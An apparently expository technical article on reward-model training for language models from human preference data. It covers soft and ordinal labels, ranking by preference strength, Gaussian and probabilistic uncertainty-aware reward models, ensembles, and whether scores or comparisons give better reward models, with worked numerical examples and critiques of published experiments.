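A label $z$ of 1 means A is clearly better, 0.5 means a tie, and 0.75 might mean A is slightly better. For a single label, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=z$, so with a label of 0.75 it is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10 and rises if the gap grows further. If a pair has several labels, the model learns their average.

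| Loss | Six slightly prefer A, four much prefer B | All ten slightly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A by 0.41 | Gap grows without limit |
| Margin (1 and 3) | A by 0.40 | Gap grows without limit |
| Scaled (1 and 3) | B by 0.69 | Gap grows without limit |
| Soft labels (0.75 and 0) | B by 0.20 | A by 1.10 |

Except for the plain loss, all these results depend on the numbers the developer assigns to the judges' words. The scaled loss favors B only if "much better" counts for more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better". The soft labels favor B only if "slightly better" is set below 0.83. The judges' answers don't determine these numbers, although answers given in a unit such as willingness to pay could.

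Wang and colleagues merge the labels for each pair into one before training, so the loss is never computed on conflicting labels for the same pair. Preferences can still conflict across pairs. For example, many judges might slightly prefer short answers on some prompts, while fewer judges much prefer long answers on others. The reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so it has to learn a single treatment of length, and the scaled loss counts the stronger preferences more heavily. On the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, the scaled loss did better than the margin loss.

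### Ordinal feedback and its assumption

Liu and colleagues provide a theory for soft labels. They call labels on any ordered set of values between 0 and 1 *ordinal feedback*, and they make one assumption about the label $Z$ that a random judge gives:

$$\mathbb E[Z\mid x,y_1,y_2]=P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\mid x).$$

The average label must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, the labels must average 0.8. With labels of 1 for "A", 0.5 for "the same" and 0 for "B", this happens if 60% of judges answer "A" and 40% answer "the same". The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess, 1,197 pounds, was one pound too low.

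If the assumption holds, finer labels and binary labels give the same result on unlimited data, because the soft-label loss is linear in the label $z$ and only the average label matters. With limited data, finer labels add less noise. In the example, the three-level labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for binary labels. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels lower the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and appears in bounds on the error on new data. The theorem improves a bound, so it doesn't guarantee that every model trained on finer labels will be better.

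The assumption is much harder to satisfy for strength than for ties. If everyone slightly prefers A, the share that prefers A is 100%, so the only unbiased label is 1. A label of 0.75 for "slightly better" would be wrong, even if it accurately describes how people feel. In the example with six judges and four, 60% prefer A but the average soft label is 0.45. For ties, the assumption holds if the judges who declare a tie would split evenly when forced to choose. Judges who follow the Rao-Kupper model come fairly close to an even split. At a gap of 1 and $\lambda=2$, 58% of those who declare a tie would pick the better response.

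Liu and colleagues suggest fixing this in the instructions by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but it asks annotators to predict what other people would prefer instead of reporting their own preference. Annotators may not know what others prefer, and their guesses are hard to check.

Their main experiment avoids the problem by simulating the labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from that probability, so the labels satisfied the assumption by construction. They trained the two small models five times on each kind of label. Accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points on pairs from the same dataset, but the gains were larger on RewardBench.

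| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the benefit came from adding a middle option, which is encouraging for developers who collect ties. However, the experiment's result applies to unbiased labels, and it is unclear whether human labels are close enough to unbiased to give the same benefit.

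### Ranking the preferences themselves

Another approach ranks preferences by strength without assigning numbers to them. *ResponseRank* sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest and applies the Plackett-Luce model to their reward gaps, with an artificial item of gap 0 fixed in last place. Suppose A beats B with a reward gap of 2, and C beats D more weakly, with a gap of 1. The model ranks gaps of 2, 1 and 0, so the correct order has probability 0.486, as in the ranking of three responses. The artificial item makes the loss account for the direction of each preference, because a negative gap would rank below it. With only one comparison, the loss is the logistic loss.

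Response times can be used to rank comparisons by strength of preference, since people often decide faster when their preference is strong. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data.

Results on real data were more mixed. MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per pair, includes response times, stated strength and agreement between annotators. Ranking pairs by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking them by stated strength (slight or clear) raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and response times didn't help, perhaps because they included the time annotators spent writing justifications. A soft label equal to the share of annotators who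 preferred a response would contain the same information as agreement. The main comparison has no such baseline, so the gain doesn't necessarily show that ranking was the right way to use agreement.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask the annotator directly. Given two comparisons, possibly from different prompts, the annotator says which preference is stronger. The model's own reward gap for the weaker preference, $\Delta_w$, then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

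$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta_s-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta_w]\big).$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that $\Delta_w$ is treated as a constant during training. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. These margins can still grow without limit as the model's rewards grow, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore capped the margins and computed them from a slowly updated copy of the model.

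Because of the stop-gradient, only the stronger preference in each question trains the model. If the developer pairs preferences at random, a preference at the 90th percentile of strength is the stronger one in 90% of its questions, and a preference at the 10th percentile is the stronger one in 10%. The first therefore trains the model nine times as often, which is why Chittepu and colleagues describe this version as related to the scaled loss. In the alternative version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger one.

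Both versions were tested with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The data came from UltraFeedback, whose AI-generated scores determined which preferences were stronger. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, equal representation raised accuracy on held-out pairs to 80.0%, against 71.2% for plain DPO, mainly by improving accuracy on weak preferences. Random pairing left accuracy at 71.1% but produced better responses. A larger reward model scored them above plain DPO's responses 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% for equal representation, 61.3% for margins taken from the true score differences and 53.7% for the scaled loss.

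With GPT-4.1-mini as the annotator and only 5,000 preferences, random pairing won 62.2% of the time and score-based margins won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a second evaluation, the difference was within the margin of error (11.1% and 10.4%). The reward model used to judge the responses was trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time. The method looks promising for DPO, but these experiments did not test it with a separate reward model, nor did they test the paper's premise that people find it easier to compare two preferences than to rate one.

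## Can a reward model learn its own uncertainty from comparisons?

All the losses described so far train a model to output one number per response, with no indication of how reliable that number is. Several newer reward models also output a measure of uncertainty, which most of them learn from ordinary comparisons. How well this can work depends on what the uncertainty is about.

### Noisy judgments and missing data

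Suppose 10,000 judges compare two answers and split evenly. The developer now knows the preference probability to within about a percentage point, but still can't predict the next judge's verdict better than chance. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty *aleatoric*. It comes from noise and disagreement in the judgments, and more labels don't reduce it.

Now suppose a reward model trained on English chat has to score two legal answers in Japanese. Judges might all agree on which is better, but the model's training data contains nothing like either answer. The model's uncertainty here is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of relevant data, and more labels for answers like these would remove it.

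A single predicted probability of 50% can't distinguish the two. Several plausible models can, at least in principle. Let $p_k$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to A beating B, and let $\bar p$ be the average over the models. The variance of the verdict then splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\text{average of }p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }p_k}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

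If every model in the ensemble predicts 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If half the models predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the total is still 0.25, but noise accounts for 0.09 and lack of data for 0.16. A developer should collect more labels in the second case. In the first, more labels won't help, and the developer has to decide whose preferences to follow.

### A mean and a variance for each response

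The usual version of Thurstone's model gives every response the same noise. A *Gaussian reward model* lets the noise differ between responses and predicts it from the text. The network has two outputs in place of one, a mean $r(x,y)$ and a standard deviation $s(x,y)$, and a judge's perception of the response follows a Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread. If the perceptions of two responses are independent, Thurstone's formula becomes

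$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

Training maximizes the likelihood of the comparisons, as before. Suppose the mean rewards differ by 1 in each of two pairs of responses. In the first pair, each response's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the better response wins 92% of the time. In the second, the standard deviations are 2, and the better response wins 64% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can represent that 64% only as a small reward gap (0.57), the same gap it would give two nearly equal responses that nobody felt strongly about.

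The standard deviation is meant to capture disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, therefore classifies models that predict a mean and a variance as measuring aleatoric uncertainty. On an unfamiliar text, the predicted standard deviation is a guess, and nothing in the loss would make it larger.

A model also learns the standard deviations rather indirectly from comparisons. When the response with the higher mean wins, less noise would improve the likelihood, and when it loses, more noise would. When the two means are equal, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the noise is, so the comparison gives no information about the noise. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), which trains a model of this kind to score images, notes this weakness and also that a model can reduce the loss from its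 ranking errors by predicting more uncertainty. If the chosen response is 2 points behind and the total noise has a standard deviation of 1, the loss is 3.78. Raising the standard deviation to 4 cuts the loss to 1.18 without correcting the order. The paper adds a penalty to discourage this.

### Averaging the logistic curve

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, start from Bradley-Terry instead of Thurstone. Their model, PURM, also predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_y$ for each response, but it treats the reward itself as uncertain and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over all its possible values. The two Gaussians again combine into one for the difference $z$:

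$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\int\sigma(z)\;\mathcal N\big(z;\;\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2\big)\,dz,$$

where $\sigma(z)$ is the logistic curve and $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density with the given mean and variance. If both standard deviations are zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The loss is the negative logarithm of the integral.

The integral has no exact formula, so the researchers draw random values of $z$ and average $\sigma(z)$. There is also a good approximation, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) use in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*:

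$$P\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

with $\mu$ and $v$ the mean and variance of the difference. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, it gives 0.777, and the exact value is 0.775. With no variance, the probability would be 0.881, so uncertainty pulls the prediction towards one half. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to individual users. They score each response for several styles and take the variance across styles, weighted by how much the user seems to care about each. If one style favors a response by 3 points, another disfavors it by 1, and the user's weights are equal, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. The predicted preference is then 65% instead of 73%. *TryOnReward* (2026) uses the same averaged loss to score computer-generated images of people wearing clothes.

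Sun, Cheng and colleagues don't use the standard deviation directly as their measure of uncertainty. They compute how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, and average the results. For two Gaussians, the overlap (known as the Bhattacharyya coefficient) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\;e^{-\mu^2/(4v)},$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are again the mean and variance of the difference. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and falls towards 0 as they separate.

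The PURM paper claims that the model captures both noise and ignorance. The test for noise reversed a growing share of the training labels. Average overlap between reward distributions rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the dominant one. The test for ignorance used mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets, where overlap was higher than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly.

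Neither test isolates the learned standard deviations. When half the labels are wrong, training pulls all the means together, and distributions with equal means overlap heavily even if their spread hasn't changed. A Bradley-Terry model's rewards would also move closer together. In the other test, overlap could be high on the unfamiliar datasets because the model was uncertain which responses were good, or because those responses were closer in quality than the ones in the chat benchmark.

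PURM scored 84.2% on RewardBench, slightly better than its Bradley-Terry counterpart at 82.9%. Averaging five Bradley-Terry models raised accuracy to 84.8% but took five times the compute. The researchers then used PURM for reinforcement learning, subtracting ten times the overlap from the mean reward. The trained language model's win rate against GPT-4o peaked at 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for Bradley-Terry and 50.3% for the best ensemble method. It also peaked later, after 960 steps instead of 640. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as Bradley-Terry. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked less well than subtracting the overlap.

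The penalty seems to help, although it isn't obvious why. Overlap is low for any response whose mean is far from the others', so a response with a mistakenly high reward gets a small penalty unless the model also gives it a large standard deviation.

### Ensembles

The most common way to measure uncertainty caused by limited data is to train several reward models with different random seeds, and sometimes on different samples of the data, then see how much their rewards differ. Where the data determine the reward, the models should agree. Developers often save computation by having the models share one large network and training only a small final part for each.

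Sources disagree about what the spread across an ensemble measures. RewardUQ treats it as ignorance, while *UBP2* (2026), a method for training simulated robots from preferences, describes it as a mixture of ignorance and noise and uses a different measure for its reward model. Both descriptions are partly right. With a fixed amount of data, noisy labels make the models differ more. But with enough data, the models would agree on a preference probability of 50% for a pair that splits the judges evenly, so the spread would shrink even though the labels were still noisy.

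A more practical problem is that two models can make identical predictions even when their rewards differ by a constant. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way and compared their scores, which ran from 1 to 20. The table shows the average variance across the ten models on the four parts of RewardBench.

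| Part of RewardBench | Variance of the better response's reward | Variance of the difference between the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning questions, the difference between the two responses' rewards has about a fiftieth of the variance of a single reward. It would have twice the variance of a single reward if the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large. Nearly all of the apparent uncertainty on these questions is therefore about the shared level of the two rewards, which doesn't affect which response ranks higher. A developer who looked only at single rewards would conclude that the models were about as uncertain on reasoning as on chat.

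RewardUQ deals with this by adding a penalty on $(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r))^2$ to each model's loss, which centers the rewards of every pair around zero. RewardUQ describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. No penalty fixes the other weakness of ensembles: all the models learn from much the same data and usually start from the same network. If they have all learned to give long answers higher rewards, they will agree with each other and be wrong.

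### What RewardUQ found

RewardUQ compares four ways of measuring a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Two use ensembles, either of small networks on top of a frozen language model or of lightweight adapters that change the language model. A third method randomly switches off parts of a model trained with DPO and measures how much its implied reward varies.

The fourth, a Bayesian linear head, keeps the language model frozen and calculates how precisely the comparisons determine the final weights. If $z$ is the list of features of a response, its uncertainty is

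$$u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum (z_c-z_r)(z_c-z_r)^\top+\lambda I,$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method assumes small weights at the start. This $H$ is a simplified version of the Fisher information matrix, without the factor $p(1-p)$ for each pair. Take $\lambda=1$ and a response with a single nonzero feature, equal to 1. If that feature differed by 1 in each of 100 training pairs, $u$ is 0.10. If it never differed, $u$ is 1. Features of the prompt alone never differ within a pair, so they too keep their full uncertainty, although they can't affect which response is better.

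To compare the methods, the researchers gave every reward an interval and called a prediction confident when the two responses' intervals didn't overlap. They ranked models mainly by

$$\frac{C_T}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-a)+0.2a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy, $C_T$ is the share of pairs that the model ordered confidently and correctly, and $C_F$ is the share it ordered confidently and wrongly. A model that is right on 80% of pairs, 40% confidently, and confidently wrong on 4% scores 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

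The Bayesian linear head led in most settings but did worse than the small-network ensemble when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The language model's size and prior training mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. When it was a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust it. Gains shrank as the models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

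All four methods were reasonably calibrated. Their predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the bounds on those probabilities by less than 0.01. The second figure is weaker evidence of calibration because the measure penalizes only bounds that are too narrow, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. RewardUQ deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so a high rank there doesn't establish that a method would prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

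### Why comparisons don't determine the variance

Gaussian reward models have a more basic problem that more data does not solve. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, because the number cancels in the formula. For example, a mean gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives the same preference probability as a gap of 10 with standard deviations of 10.

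A single multiplier shared by all responses would do little harm, since it only changes the unit of measurement. But judges normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own multiplier and its own added constant. A standard deviation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another may therefore reflect different multipliers rather than different levels of uncertainty.

Even within one prompt, there are usually too few comparisons. With $K$ responses, the model has $K$ means and $K$ standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, doesn't change the preference probabilities, so the model has only $2K-2$ quantities to learn. Unlimited data would provide one preference probability per pair, or $K(K-1)/2$ in total.

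| Responses to the prompt | Free quantities | Preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

Two or three responses therefore can't be enough, and most preference datasets have only two per prompt. Four might be enough, but no number of responses guarantees it. If all the means are equal, every probability is 50% and the data contain no information about the noise. (Thurstone's minimum was five because he also had to estimate a correlation.)

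Suppose that response A beats response B in 76% of comparisons, B beats response C in 76%, and A beats C in 92%. All three rows of the next table fit these figures exactly. Each cell gives a mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Explanation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | 2.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) |
| A divides the judges | 4.47 (3.00) | 1.79 (2.32) | 0 (1.00) |
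| C divides the judges | 4.47 (1.00) | 2.68 (2.32) | 0 (3.00) |

A million more comparisons wouldn't reveal which response is the controversial one.

The order of the means is the same in every row. This holds in general because unequal Gaussian noise never brings the better response's win rate below one half. A Gaussian reward model therefore still learns the order of the responses that judges compared, subject to the usual problems of pooling different judges. Developers use Gaussian reward models to estimate uncertainty, but the models can't reliably learn it from comparisons.

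The averaged logistic loss can in principle distinguish uncertainty from the scale of the rewards, because the logistic curve has a fixed width that doesn't grow with them. In practice the difference is very small. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with no spread give probabilities of 0.731 for neighbors and 0.881 for the best against the worst. If we double the rewards and give each a standard deviation of 1.95, the probabilities become 0.729 and 0.888. Telling the two cases apart would take thousands of judgments of the same pair.

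A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so it can't fit a separate explanation to each one. This narrows the possible solutions but doesn't guarantee the right one. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer2 produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations, which suggests that it had not separated quality from disagreement.

### Coarse grades as anchors

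The paper's remedy is to add a little information about single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which indicate whether it passes a lower threshold $\tau_1$ and a higher threshold $\tau_2$. This is the same as grading it bad, normal or good. Under the Gaussian model, a response passes threshold $\tau_k$ with probability

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right).$$

Writing $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

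$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1 and a response passes them with probabilities 0.841 and 0.5. Then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 1. If the response passed the lower threshold with probability 0.691 instead, $z_1$ would be 0.5, and the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2. A single threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns.

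In this solution the grades alone are enough to estimate everything, and the comparisons only make the estimates more precise. The solution also requires graders and comparers to perceive quality the same way, and all graders to use the same thresholds. If some graders are strict and others lenient, the model will count the difference between them as disagreement about the response.

The paper proves that if comparisons and grades both come from the assumed model, the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones. The error shrinks roughly like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset, $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true functions are, and $d$ is the number of features. Like the similar rate for ordinary reward models, this is too slow to be useful if $d$ is in the thousands. In a simulation with small artificial inputs, the method estimated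 both the means and standard deviations well. It still beat a Gaussian model trained without grades when the researchers randomly changed up to 40% of the grades.

They then trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had labeled each pair: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The graded labels came from models rather than directly from people. The researchers took scores from a Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and split each set of scores into three grades. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on two of the datasets.

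| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, share of judges as soft label | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdict | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Gaussian, no grades | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Gaussian, grades from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian, grades from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Gaussian, grades from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

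Without grades, the Gaussian model was about as accurate as Bradley-Terry. Adding the grades improved accuracy by up to 9 points. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, the grades helped much less. The graded models beat soft-label Bradley-Terry by 0.5 to 2.1 points when trained on HelpSteer3 and by 1.5 to 2.0 points when trained on PersonalLLM. When trained on MultiPref, the version with grades from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 1.1 points worse.

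The experiment doesn't establish that the improvement came from a properly identified variance. The graded models learned from a strong AI system's grades as well as from the comparisons, and none of the Bradley-Terry baselines had those grades. Training on the grades might have improved any reward model.

The standard deviation also means something different when the grades come from a reward model. The theory assumes that a controversial response sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails, but a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its grade is fixed. The standard deviation can then measure how hard it is to predict the Skywork model's score from the text, but not how much people disagree.

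There is better evidence that the learned standard deviations are useful. They were less correlated with the means when the models were trained with grades. The researchers used the models trained on MultiPref for best-of-n sampling and judged the results with a stronger reward model. Ranking candidates by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, which penalizes a large standard deviation, gave better responses than ranking them by a higher quantile. In reinforcement learning, the models trained with grades stayed stable, while the Gaussian model trained without them quickly got worse. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly fell with half of the grades, so the method doesn't need a grade for every response. This matters because human graders would cost far more than an AI judge.

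### A distribution over quality grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops the Gaussian altogether. Its model reads a prompt and one response and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. It needs no new output layer, since the researchers take the language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to 1. The probability that response $y_c$ beats response $y_r$ is the probability that a grade drawn for $y_c$ is higher than one drawn for $y_r$:

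$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_c(i)\sum_{j<i}p_r(j).$$

If the chosen response gets a 6 or an 8 with equal probability, and the rejected one a 5 or a 7 with equal probability, then the probability $P$ that the chosen response gets the higher grade is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The loss is $-\log P$. The reward used later is the average grade, which is 7 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one. No random sampling is needed because the number of possible grades is finite.

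The researchers say the spread of the distribution measures the model's confidence and also represents disagreement among annotators. The shape is flexible enough for this, since a distribution can have one peak at 2 and another at 8. But a more flexible shape makes the identification problem worse. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B. The model fits this perfectly if B always gets a 5 and A gets a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise. It fits equally well if A always gets a 5 and B gets a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 9 otherwise.

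The response that wins more often can even have the lower average grade. If B always gets a 5, and A gets a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise, A wins 60% of the time, but its average grade is 4. This can't happen in a Gaussian model, because the distribution is symmetric.

The paper's solution is again a coarse grade for each response. Bad responses should get 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9, and training moves probability into the labeled range. A simple version of this loss treats all grades within a range alike, which removes the incentive to separate the two responses further. The final version counts additional combinations of grades to restore that incentive. Pairs without grades can stay in the training data.

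Without the coarse grades, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks. GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models in the comparison, reached 71.3%. In a fairer test, replacing only the model's loss with Bradley-Terry's lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Using the most likely grade as the reward, instead of the average grade, lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points because so many responses tied.

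The coarse grades changed overall accuracy on these benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. The researchers suspect errors in the grades, which came from an AI system with light manual correction. On role-playing conversations, where people had graded the responses more carefully, the grades raised the overall score from 68.1% to 70.2%. Bradley-Terry with a margin reached 67.9%, so in this test the grades accounted for 2.1 points of the 2.3-point improvement over it, and predicting a distribution for the other 0.2.

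The grades helped more with the level of the rewards. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and the model trained with grades mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. Its calibration error, measured on the three quality levels, was 5.2%, compared with 10.6% for the model trained without grades.

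## Which data train the better reward model when all else is equal?

Comparing published reward models rarely answers this question, because two models trained on different kinds of labels usually also differ in their prompts, responses, raters and starting language model. Any of these differences can matter more than the kind of label.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that Llama-3-70B models trained on the original HelpSteer dataset score below 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons, while those trained on HelpSteer2 score above 80%. Both datasets consist of graded scores, but HelpSteer had one annotator per response and HelpSteer2 had three to five. The starting model matters too. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same HelpSteer2 scores.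 Accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 72.9% for the version that had only learned to predict text to 84.2% for one that had also learned to imitate good answers.

### The same responses, scored and compared

To make the test fair, Wang and colleagues had the same annotators judge the same responses in both formats. Annotators scored both responses to a prompt on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose one of six options for which response was better and by how much. They also wrote down their reasons.

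Three to five people labeled most pairs. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs where these still differed by more than two steps. Removing those pairs and the 22% that were near-ties left 7,118, of which 6,766 were for training.

In about 12% of pairs, annotators consistently preferred one response even though both had equal helpfulness scores. In another 7.4%, the helpfulness scores differed but the comparisons averaged out to no preference. Comparisons therefore distinguished between the responses in somewhat more pairs than scores did.

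The paper measures agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after the filtering and 0.878 without the near-ties. The last figure is higher than the 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, and Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of reliable data.

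The raw figure is a better guide than the filtered ones to how much annotators agreed. If a pair has five labels, at least three must favor the same response, and labels on the same side are never more than two steps apart, so the pair always passes the filter, however much its annotators disagree. If five annotators labeled every pair at random, keeping the closest three labels would still give a kappa of almost 0.9. The annotators were clearly not guessing, though, since their comparisons correlate closely with their scores.

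### A near tie on RewardBench

The researchers trained all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some were regression models, trained to predict the scores by minimizing squared error, and others were Bradley-Terry models trained on the comparisons. RewardBench measured how often each model gave the better of two responses the higher reward, averaged over four categories.

| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
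|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

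(Weight extrapolation pushes the network's weights further in the direction in which the comparisons had already moved them.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format "does not matter too much", as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded, including strength of preference. They also think scores and comparisons complement each other, because the model trained on both did best. That model led the public ranking of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

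The paper gives no error bars for these scores. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of test items alone. The researchers tried three learning rates for each model, tested up to four saved versions per run, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. They tried 28 step sizes for the extrapolation. When they removed 42 prompts that shared a phrase with RewardBench, the score of the model at 93.7 fell to 93.3.

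The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is therefore no evidence for either format. The plain loss's 1.5-point deficit is more likely to be real, and the gain from combining scores and comparisons could be partly luck. Some choices unrelated to format mattered just as much. When the researchers kept the pairs with widely spread labels and used every label instead of the closest three, the combined model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.3.

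### How fair was the test?

The annotators scored both responses on five qualities before comparing them. People who only compare might read less carefully, or they might notice things that scoring would distract them from. The experiment can't show which. It also can't show which format gives the better reward model for the same money, because NVIDIA paid for both labels on every pair.

The amounts of training data also differed. The regression models made two passes over all of HelpSteer2, about 20,000 scored responses. The Bradley-Terry models made only one pass over 6,766 pairs of responses, because a second made them overfit. The regression models also learned from near-ties, which the comparison data left out.

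RewardBench only checks whether a model ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the absolute value of a reward is meaningful. The regression model's rewards mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final comparison-trained model gave RewardBench's responses rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to keep everything above a threshold.

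To test the labels more directly, the researchers also turned HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores into comparisons and used them in place of the real ones. The helpfulness model started at 93.0. Training it further on the converted scores gave 92.9, while training it on the real comparisons gave 93.7. They also trained language models with DPO, which needs no reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer, the model trained on real comparisons won 40.4% of the time and the one trained on converted scores won 32.6%. The standard errors were 1.7 and 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

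This is the paper's best evidence that people's comparisons contain information their scores don't. But on MT-Bench, where the AI judge scores single answers from 1 to 10, the two models were almost equal (8.66 and 8.61). In earlier work with GPT-3.5's labels, the advantage of training on comparisons similarly appeared when the evaluators also compared answers.

### The same data with forty smaller models

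Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the test with the same two datasets and 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Regression did better on 37 of the models and averaged 13 points higher across all 40. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, regression scored 83.2% and Bradley-Terry scored 68.7%.

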